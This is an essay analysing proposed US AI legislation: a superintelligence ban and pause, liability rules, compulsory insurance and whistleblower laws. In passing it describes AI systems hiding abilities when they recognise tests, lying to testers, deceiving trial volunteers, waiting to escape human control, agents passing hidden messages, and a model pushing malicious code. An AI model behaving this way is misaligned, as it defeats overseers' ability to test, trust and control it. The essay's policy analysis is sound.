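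### What the bill would prohibit

The bill would treat a system as superintelligence if it met either of two definitions, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The first covers a system whose cognitive performance exceeds people's in most domains or tasks. The second covers a system that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

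The sponsors seem to have narrowed the first definition before they introduced the bill. Sanders and Casar's original summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that merely matched people across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day they published it, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that the company's president said Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the original wording would have banned Astra.

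A second prohibition covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which the bill defines as any that "could lead to" superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that the bill lists six of these traits. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one, even if it were used only inside the company. The list includes the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

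The pause would start at once and cover systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, the threshold at which the EU's strictest duties apply. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips could perform that many operations in about 28 hours. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Developers would then need a charter from the department. They would have to submit a plan before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it.

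The department would have complete access to developers' computers and buildings, and would monitor frontier systems at every stage, including development. It would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Its secretary could change the definition of "advanced" AI as the technology developed. This would keep the threshold current as training became more efficient, but it would give one official a great deal of discretion.

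Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Wilkins adds that employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as legal action forcing a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

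Finally, the bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, working with allies and using export controls. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) quotes Sanders comparing this to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The comparison supports seeking agreements better than it supports the pause, because the 1987 treaty made both countries destroy missiles and admit inspectors, while the pause would bind American developers whether or not China agreed to anything.

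### Which cause each provision addresses

| Provision | Diagnosis it assumes | Effect if charities built AI but could not control it | Effect if companies built AI that did exactly what they intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Technical | Prevents the main danger | Stops an owner from using it to seize power, but gives up its benefits |
| Ban on precursor traits | Technical | Prevents dangerous systems earlier | Reduces hacking and weapons risks from users |
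| Pause | Technical and race | Gives time for research and rules | Costs time and adds little safety |
| Charters and approval | Technical | Helps if the tests work | Limits misuse, but may favour large companies |
| International policy | Race | Restrains foreign developers too | Restrains foreign owners who want power |

The penalties would help enforce all of these rules. Shareholders would lose their investment if their company were dissolved, but a charity's directors would also want to avoid its closure.

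No provision in the table taxes the companies, breaks them up or gives the public a share of their profits. If the profit-centred diagnosis is right and the technical problem is minor, the bill would do little about the harms that matter most. The medical practice that replaced four doctors with an AI assistant could keep using it, unless the assistant had one of the banned traits. Preventing a future superintelligence would protect some other jobs and stop anyone from gaining the power that comes with owning one.

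The bill is a better remedy if the cause of AI risk is technical than if it is profit, because its main prohibitions apply regardless of why somebody builds a system. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the superintelligence ban applies to every "person or entity", so it would cover universities and non-profits as well as companies. Unlike SB 53, the ban makes no exception for developers with little revenue.

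It is less clear that the ban would bind the American government. The summary does not mention government programmes, and American courts presume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise. The Supreme Court applied that presumption to the Postal Service in a 2019 patent case. "Entity" might cover an agency, but a court would have to decide. A government lawyer could argue that Congress meant to restrain companies, and could cite many speeches about oligarchs as evidence. Congress should settle this by naming federal agencies, including military and intelligence agencies, in the prohibition.

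The rule for ending the pause also doesn't fully fit the technical diagnosis, because hiring staff and writing rules would not show that anyone had learned to control advanced AI. A president who disliked the pause could fill the department quickly and approve weak rules to end it, while senators who wanted a longer pause could refuse to confirm a secretary. After Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, Republican opposition kept the Senate from confirming a director until 2013. That delay weakened the regulator, but a similar delay here might extend the pause for years.

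### Whether today's AI would be illegal

Reason's main criticism is that the bill would outlaw systems for what they could do, before they had done any harm. This is deliberate, and the technical diagnosis gives a good reason for it. If a superintelligence could prevent people from shutting it down, a law that applied only after harm had occurred would come too late. Governments already forbid people to keep some dangerous things, such as nerve gas, even if they haven't hurt anyone.

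The criticism of the definitions is stronger. The definition based on human performance does not specify which humans to compare models with. The best models can already translate, write software and solve university mathematics better than an average person, who cannot do most of those things at all. If the comparison is with the leading expert in each field, today's models probably do not meet the definition. Congress could remove much of this doubt by specifying the comparison.

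It is harder to test whether a system could disempower humanity. Nobody can safely let one try, so a regulator would have to rely on indirect evidence. METR attributed the low risk from Anthropic's July models mostly to their limited capabilities, which suggests that the models did not meet this definition. But a system that recognised the tests could hide its abilities.

The precursor traits apply to existing systems much more easily. Reason points out that the sponsors said in September that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list. The phrase "greatly accelerate" would apply to a system that made human researchers much faster, though a lawyer might argue that automating parts of research is not the same as automating the process of research.

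The trait of deceiving humans could cover even more systems. Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players in 2019, deceived them whenever it bluffed. A judge might exclude it because nobody thinks it was on its way to superintelligence, but might also decide that Congress had settled the question by putting deception on the list. A better definition would cover only deception of the people responsible for supervising a system, such as when a model lies to testers at Anthropic or OpenAI about what it has done.

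The word "possess" creates another problem, because safety researchers train small models to deceive in order to study how to detect deception. Sanders and Casar's summary does not mention an exception for these researchers. Without one, a law meant to prevent deceptive AI could block research that would help to control it. Defenders who use AI to find security flaws would have a similar complaint, especially if criminals could still use foreign models.

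The criminal penalties make precise definitions more important. Reason notes that the penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. American criminal law generally treats people as reckless if they know about a substantial risk and ignore it. This standard suits AI because developers can cause misalignment without intending it. But if most advanced models already have a banned trait, every developer knows that its next model probably will too, so ordinary work could look reckless. A company that discovered such a trait after training would also have a reason to hide it, unless the law protected developers that reported promptly.

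In his replies, Casar defends mandatory rules more than he defends the bill's definitions. Roll Call reports that he said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. He also said that letting companies set rules according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". The sponsors add that the developers had promised to stop in dangerous circumstances. Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if they could not operate their systems safely.

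Those promises applied only if safeguards were inadequate, while the precursor ban applies to any system with a listed ability, whatever its safeguards. A model that can find security flaws might be safe in a well-monitored laboratory and dangerous on the open internet. The bill could account for this by making most of the traits trigger an inspection, with a power to stop development if the precautions were inadequate. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary treats self-modification as a warning sign, which is much milder than the outright prohibition that Reason describes.

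The bill's permanent ban on superintelligence has drawn separate objections. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps lasting several years, may be necessary, but he opposes a permanent, unilateral ban. ITIF (2026) objects that stopping more capable AI would mean giving up medical discoveries, scientific progress and lower costs for families.

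Whether those losses are worth accepting depends on whether people can learn to control superintelligence. Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar* quotes Casar describing superintelligence as AI too powerful for humans to control or turn off. Under the bill's definitions, however, the ban would also cover a system that was much more capable than people but always obeyed them. A future Congress could repeal the ban after a technical breakthrough, and the bill could make repeal easier by requiring regular reviews of the evidence. Supporters who also fear concentrated power might prefer to keep the ban anyway.

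### A narrower ban on self-improvement

In November, Casar proposed starting with a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement. He told an interviewer that such a bill should be a priority for the new Congress and might attract Republican support. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had already announced his own legislation, which includes a temporary ban on recursive AI, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

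Casar's bill came just after METR estimated, according to Reason, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the acceleration came from using AI in the company's research.

A narrower bill would not affect chatbots and medical tools, but it would still need to define carefully what it bans. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. Yet when the interviewer asked Casar how a ban would work, he pointed to the Act.

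An engineer who uses an AI system to correct a few lines of training code poses little danger, and banning this would also affect ordinary programming. In a more advanced case, hundreds of agents run experiments overnight, but human researchers choose the next experiment each morning. In the most extreme case, a system designs and trains its successor, which then does the same, and nobody approves the steps. A law that banned only this last case would be easy to justify, but it might miss most of the acceleration that METR measured while people were still involved. A law against any AI system that greatly accelerated research would also cover the overnight experiments, but it would require a way to measure the acceleration.

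Congress could instead require human approval before each major training run and a waiting period before a new model helps build the next, as Amodei has proposed. Inspectors could check compliance with both rules more easily than they could determine whether research has become "recursive". They would still need access to developers' internal work, because self-improvement can happen entirely before a product's release. Casar's broader bill would provide that access through the new department, so a skinny bill without the department would need to assign inspections to an existing agency.

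In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues for beginning instead with a committee drawn from both chambers to address the danger of automated AI research. The committee could work out the definitions, but the article describes the threat as urgent, and hearings alone would not slow a developer.

### What the slogans do to the bill's support

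Some opponents react more to the sponsors' politics than to the text. The Patriot Post's *Sanders Wants to Criminalize AI* (2026), a conservative article published before the bill was introduced, accuses "the socialist senator" of using the AI industry as an excuse for more government control. Casar's language encourages this reaction. Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026), in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*, quote him urging Democrats to become "AI populists" and warning that AI will turn billionaires into trillionaires. A Republican who fears losing control of AI but likes low taxes might reasonably expect the next proposal to be Sanders's bill to take half of the AI companies' shares.

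Attacks on powerful technology companies can also win Republican support. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, attended a conference on AI with Sanders and has opposed data centres alongside him. Cappelletti reports that several current employees of the companies endorsed the bill despite these attacks, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The engineer thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

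Other potential allies objected to how much the bill would do. Marcus was comfortable with Sanders's social-media post calling for a pause but opposed the bill because it went further. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but withheld its endorsement and asked for "a more measured approach". Narrower definitions might win over both even if the speeches stayed the same. There is little evidence yet about how many votes the rhetoric loses.

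The rhetoric may matter more when Congress amends the bill. If Anthropic or OpenAI suggested a better definition of deception, sponsors who had called their executives oligarchs would find it awkward to accept, even if it closed a loophole. Sanders and Casar could avoid some of this awkwardness by asking independent researchers to write the technical definitions.

A more dangerous amendment would exempt a publicly owned AI project. It would fit Sanders's statement that the American people, not "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", must determine humanity's future, and it could attract legislators who want to stay ahead of China. But a publicly owned system would be no easier to control, and the exemption would let the government build what the bill is meant to prevent.

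## Liability and whistleblower protection

Liability law lets injured people claim money from whoever harmed them, and whistleblower law protects employees who report wrongdoing or danger. Neither requires a legislature to decide in advance which AI systems are too dangerous, so both can attract people who disagree about a ban. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has sponsored both kinds of bill with Democrats. But people who blame profit need these laws to do different things than people who blame an unsolved technical problem.

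### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Suppose the AI assistant in the medical practice recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug, and a patient's kidneys fail. American tort law, which lets people sue over injuries, gives the patient several possible claims against the developer.

In a negligence claim, the patient must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. The patient would probably win if the developer never tested the assistant on doses, but would lose and bear the cost of the injury if the developer tested it as thoroughly as any competent company would.

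Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm even if it took every precaution. Courts apply this rule to activities, such as blasting, that remain dangerous however carefully people do them. A demolition company that sends a rock through a neighbour's roof must pay for the roof, even if its staff did everything correctly.

A person bringing a product liability claim must show that the product was defective. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in a single bottle, and the maker is strictly liable for it. A design defect is present in every copy, and courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. Inadequate warnings can also make a product defective. Courts are beginning to treat AI systems as products. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a judge allowed a product liability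 claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed.

The four doctors the practice dismissed have no claim under any of these rules, because the assistant did what its developer promised. Liability therefore does little about job losses or concentrated power.

If AI is risky because companies skip known safety work to save money, negligence law may be enough, since the skipped work is evidence of carelessness. If the cause is technical and nobody knows how to make the systems safe, a developer can take all the care known to its profession, still release something disastrous, and have a good defence against a negligence claim. Strict liability is therefore needed in the technical case. It would make the developer pay anyway, which gives it a reason to hold back a system it doesn't understand.

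A model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes caused by models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The Institute's technical argument compares frontier AI to blasting. The Institute also argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when they cannot get evidence held in the developers' laboratories. That argument should appeal equally to someone who thinks the companies are hiding things for profit.

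### The AI LEAD Act

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937) in September 2025. Their case for it was mostly about profit. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by Hawley's office, Durbin accuses "greedy tech companies" of designing chatbots to protect "their own bottom line". The bill's findings mention several teenagers who died after, in the sponsors' words, a chatbot exploited them.

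The bill would let people sue a developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise about the product, or selling it in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. The last claim carries strict liability, so the developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care". Developers could not use contracts to waive these rights. The bill defines a "person" to include government entities, so it would apply to a ministry that built AI as well as to a company.

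Bexis (2025), writing on a blog about drug and medical-device litigation, points out that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. Misalignment resembles a manufacturing defect because the system departs from what its developer intended, but the bill counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of the design. A plaintiff who claims careless design must prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". This claim would therefore be hardest to win if the technical diagnosis is right and no developer knows how to build a reliably controllable model, because the plaintiff would have no alternative to point to.

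The strict claim doesn't mention an alternative design, but the bill doesn't define when an AI system is defective, so a court might apply the same test. Congress could borrow an answer from another model bill by the Future of Life Institute (2026), which lists human control mechanisms among the factors a court should consider.

Both claims also depend on the product's condition when the developer sold or distributed it. OpenAI never sold the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face would probably have to rely on state negligence law, which the bill mostly leaves in place.

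After that attack, Hawley turned to AI agents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by agents. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley planned to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, because the victim generally has to show that somebody knew about the risk. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at Hawley's hearing, warned that some criminal laws require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability.

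A week later Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Hugging Face was such a third party because it had no part in OpenAI's test.

Congress has passed none of these bills. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists that bill as still in the Senate Judiciary Committee. Durbin is retiring, so if the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, Hawley or another senator would have to reintroduce it. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) says that the new Democratic majority may clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm.

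### Damage larger than the company

A court can take only what a company has, so a company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it. If the chance of this disaster is 1%, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the company expects to pay at most $10 billion. It would therefore refuse to spend $20 billion on a precaution that removed the risk, although the precaution would save society five times its cost. The victims would probably receive much less than $1 trillion, because most of the company's value comes from expected future profits, which the disaster would destroy.

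Owners of AI companies have a reason to avoid human extinction because they want to live. Liability law adds nothing to that reason, since no court would exist afterward to hold them liable.

A small charity has even fewer assets to lose. A ministry pays damages with taxpayers' money, and the officials responsible may keep their jobs.

The AI LEAD Act lets victims claim from the deployer, the organisation that runs the system, if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. A hospital that deploys AI, for example, then has a reason to avoid developers with a bad reputation or little money. But the hospital cannot see how a developer trained its model, and it is usually much poorer than a frontier developer. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would exempt deployers for much the same reasons.

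Liability does have an advantage over the fear of a disaster when developers are racing. In the two-developer model, the cost of a shared disaster cancels out, so the gain from deploying is *V* − *L*. Damages fall only on the developer responsible, so if its system has a probability *r* of causing a disaster for which it must pay *F*, its gain falls to *V* − *L* − *rF*. But the company's assets limit this effect too. At a 2% risk, a company worth $1 trillion expects to pay at most $20 billion, which would not stop it from chasing a lead worth $50 billion.

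### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. He therefore wants courts to collect some of the money before a catastrophe happens, by awarding punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a system causes a smaller harm that could have been far worse.

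Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* illustrates this with an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug and deceives people into taking part. Volunteers who fall ill could sue, and ordinary damages would cover their losses. But a more cunning system with the same fault might have behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control. Under Weil's proposal, the developer would also pay for taking that risk.

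In a simplified version, let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe that causes harm *H*, and let *q* be the probability of a near miss. For the developer to expect to pay the full cost of the risk, the punitive award *P* must satisfy *qP* = *pH*, so

*P* = *pH*/*q*.

If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, and the chance of a near miss is 1 in 100, the award is $100 billion, which a company worth $1 trillion could pay. But if a near miss is no more likely than the catastrophe, the award is $10 trillion, which is more than the company could pay.

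More generally, a company with assets *A* can pay the award only if near misses are at least *H*/*A* times as likely as the catastrophe, which is ten times in this example. At $10 million a life, the extinction of 8 billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, so near misses would have to be 80,000 times as likely as extinction. A smaller award could still encourage caution, but it would not make the company bear the full risk.

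Weil's proposal therefore needs many warnings. In an essay published by the Institute for Law & AI, where he is a senior fellow, Weil accepts that liability handles such risks badly if warnings are unlikely. The proposal suits clumsy systems better than the very capable ones that MIRI fears, because very capable systems would have reason to hide their aims.

Critics also object that developers might work on preventing near misses rather than catastrophes. Weil replies in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that courts should award more when the cheapest way to prevent the near miss would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. For example, a developer could stop its agents from deceiving volunteers in drug trials by blocking the agents' email, which would leave the tendency to deceive intact, or by changing the training to remove that tendency. This is a good answer in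 principle, but juries would have to decide how much a fix reduces the larger risk, which even researchers with access to the model often can't determine.

The American constitution is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be constitutional. If the attack had cost Hugging Face $5 million, an award of much more than $45 million would be in doubt, but Weil's formula could produce one of billions. Some near misses also leave nobody with a substantial loss to sue over. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 failed to get its malicious code accepted, so the project's maintainer lost little or nothing. A legislature could let a regulator collect the penalty instead, which would make it much like a charge on risk.

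In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) answers three scholars who consider liability a stopgap until proper regulation arrives. His strongest point is that liability makes developers bear the risks they create for others. He may be right to give it the central role for moderate harms, but his critics have the better case about the largest ones, because the central remedy should not depend on the luck of getting a warning first.

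### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy insurance. A Harvard College (2026) notice of one of his talks describes requirements that grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Insurance would guarantee some money for victims and make developers pay for risk before any harm occurred.

Suppose the law requires $100 billion of cover, and the insurer puts the chance of a full claim at 1% a year. The annual premium must then be at least $1 billion. If the insurer thinks live monitoring would halve the risk, the developer can save about $500 million a year by installing it. The developer has this incentive even if its managers think a disaster is impossible, because the insurer's estimate determines the price.

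Nuclear power suggests how much of a disaster's cost such cover might meet. Owners of American reactors must buy private insurance, and after a large accident they must all pay into a shared fund. The insurance and the fund together provide about $16 billion. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that the Fukushima disaster would cost 21.5 trillion yen, or nearly $200 billion, so the American arrangement would cover less than a tenth of the cost of a similar disaster. But the shared fund gives each owner a financial reason to care about safety at other companies' reactors. A similar fund for AI would give Anthropic a financial stake in whether OpenAI monitors its tests, which would be useful if rivalry is the main danger.

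Insurers usually set prices by studying past claims, but AI catastrophes have no such history. Insurers would have to rely on the same tests as a licensing agency, so if a model behaved well only in tests, its developer would pay a lower premium. If insurance were compulsory and insurers refused to cover a model, the model would in effect be banned. That might be the right result, but legislators may prefer to have a public body make that decision instead of private companies. Insurance also could not compensate anyone after human extinction, and neither could a court.

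### Two whistleblower laws

Lawsuits over negligence or recklessness need evidence of what people at the company knew, and employees are often the first to have it. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), which Republican U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect those who report it. California's SB 53 already protects a smaller group.

| | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | SB 53 |
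|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they may report | Security lapses that could allow theft of advanced AI, violations of federal law involving AI, and failures to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 |
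| Whom they may tell | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or someone at the company with authority to act | California's attorney general, federal authorities, or someone at the company with authority to act |
| Remedy for retaliation | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensation and legal fees | A court order against the retaliation, and legal fees |

Under Grassley's bill, an employee fired for making a report would first file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary had not decided within 180 days, the employee could ask for a jury trial in federal court. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that the employee must report in good faith but need not prove that anyone broke the law.

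SB 53's narrower coverage could exclude an engineer who notices strange behaviour while working on a model's training but has no responsibility for safety. Other Californian law protects employees who report illegal acts, but a dangerous training run may be legal. Unlike Grassley's bill, SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to tell an employee who uses it each month what they have done about the report.

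Neither law specifically protects someone who goes to a newspaper. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, wants Grassley's bill to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. That would be a sensible addition, although a transcript that shows how to make a weapon should still go to an official rather than to the public.

Grassley's bill has bipartisan sponsors, and 22 groups support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. BillTrack50 lists no action since the bill was referred to a Senate committee on the day Grassley introduced it. A separate House draft would make the leading state protections national, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

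### Why both camps want whistleblowers

People who blame profit for AI risk expect companies to hide information that would cost them money. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave American officials and journalists internal research that linked the company's Instagram service to worse body image among some teenage girls. The public needed someone to release information that Facebook already had.

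In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had threatened to take back shares that departing employees had already earned unless they signed a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the threat. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those who refused to sign, testified at Hawley's hearing in 2026. Grassley's bill would prevent contracts from taking away an employee's protection for reporting a danger to Congress.

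The technical diagnosis supports whistleblower protection for a different reason, which would apply even if the developer were an honest charity. Outsiders cannot watch a model being trained, and they may not be able to tell from the finished model what happened during training. In an announcement of support for the bill from the Office of Senator Chris Coons (2025), the campaigner Brad Carson notes that employees have "firsthand knowledge" of dangerous practices. For example, no regulator or customer could have seen the agents' message board that an OpenAI team noticed before the attack on Hugging Face.

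The profit and technical explanations of AI risk call for somewhat different whistleblower laws. An employee who reports that a company has buried its own research can go to a prosecutor, who can recognise concealment. A report that AI agents have begun leaving one another messages has to go to someone who can interpret it, such as AISI in Britain. It may also fail to show a "substantial and specific danger", because the employee may know only that the behaviour is strange. If Congress wants early warnings of misalignment, it should protect reports of serious unexplained behaviour even when nobody has done anything wrong.

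Someone can also speak out without revealing anything hidden. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September partly because people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". His warning alarmed the public, but several heads of AI companies had said similar things, and a regulator would have learned more from a transcript or a test result.

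### Dangers that nobody has noticed

An employee can report only what somebody inside the company has seen. If a model behaves well in every test because it recognises the tests, its developers may sincerely believe it is safe, and even employees willing to speak out would have nothing to report. Agents now handle more of the work inside AI companies, so there may also be fewer people in a position to notice a problem.

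Liability also cannot reveal such a danger before it causes harm. Strict liability gives a developer a reason to look for hidden faults, because it must pay for the harm they cause whether or not it knew about them. A recklessness rule can discourage looking, because it is harder to convict a company of ignoring a risk it never found. Whistleblower protection might also tempt a dishonest company to investigate less, so that its staff have less to disclose. A legal duty to test and monitor would counter both incentives, but it would not help with faults that the testing and monitoring miss.
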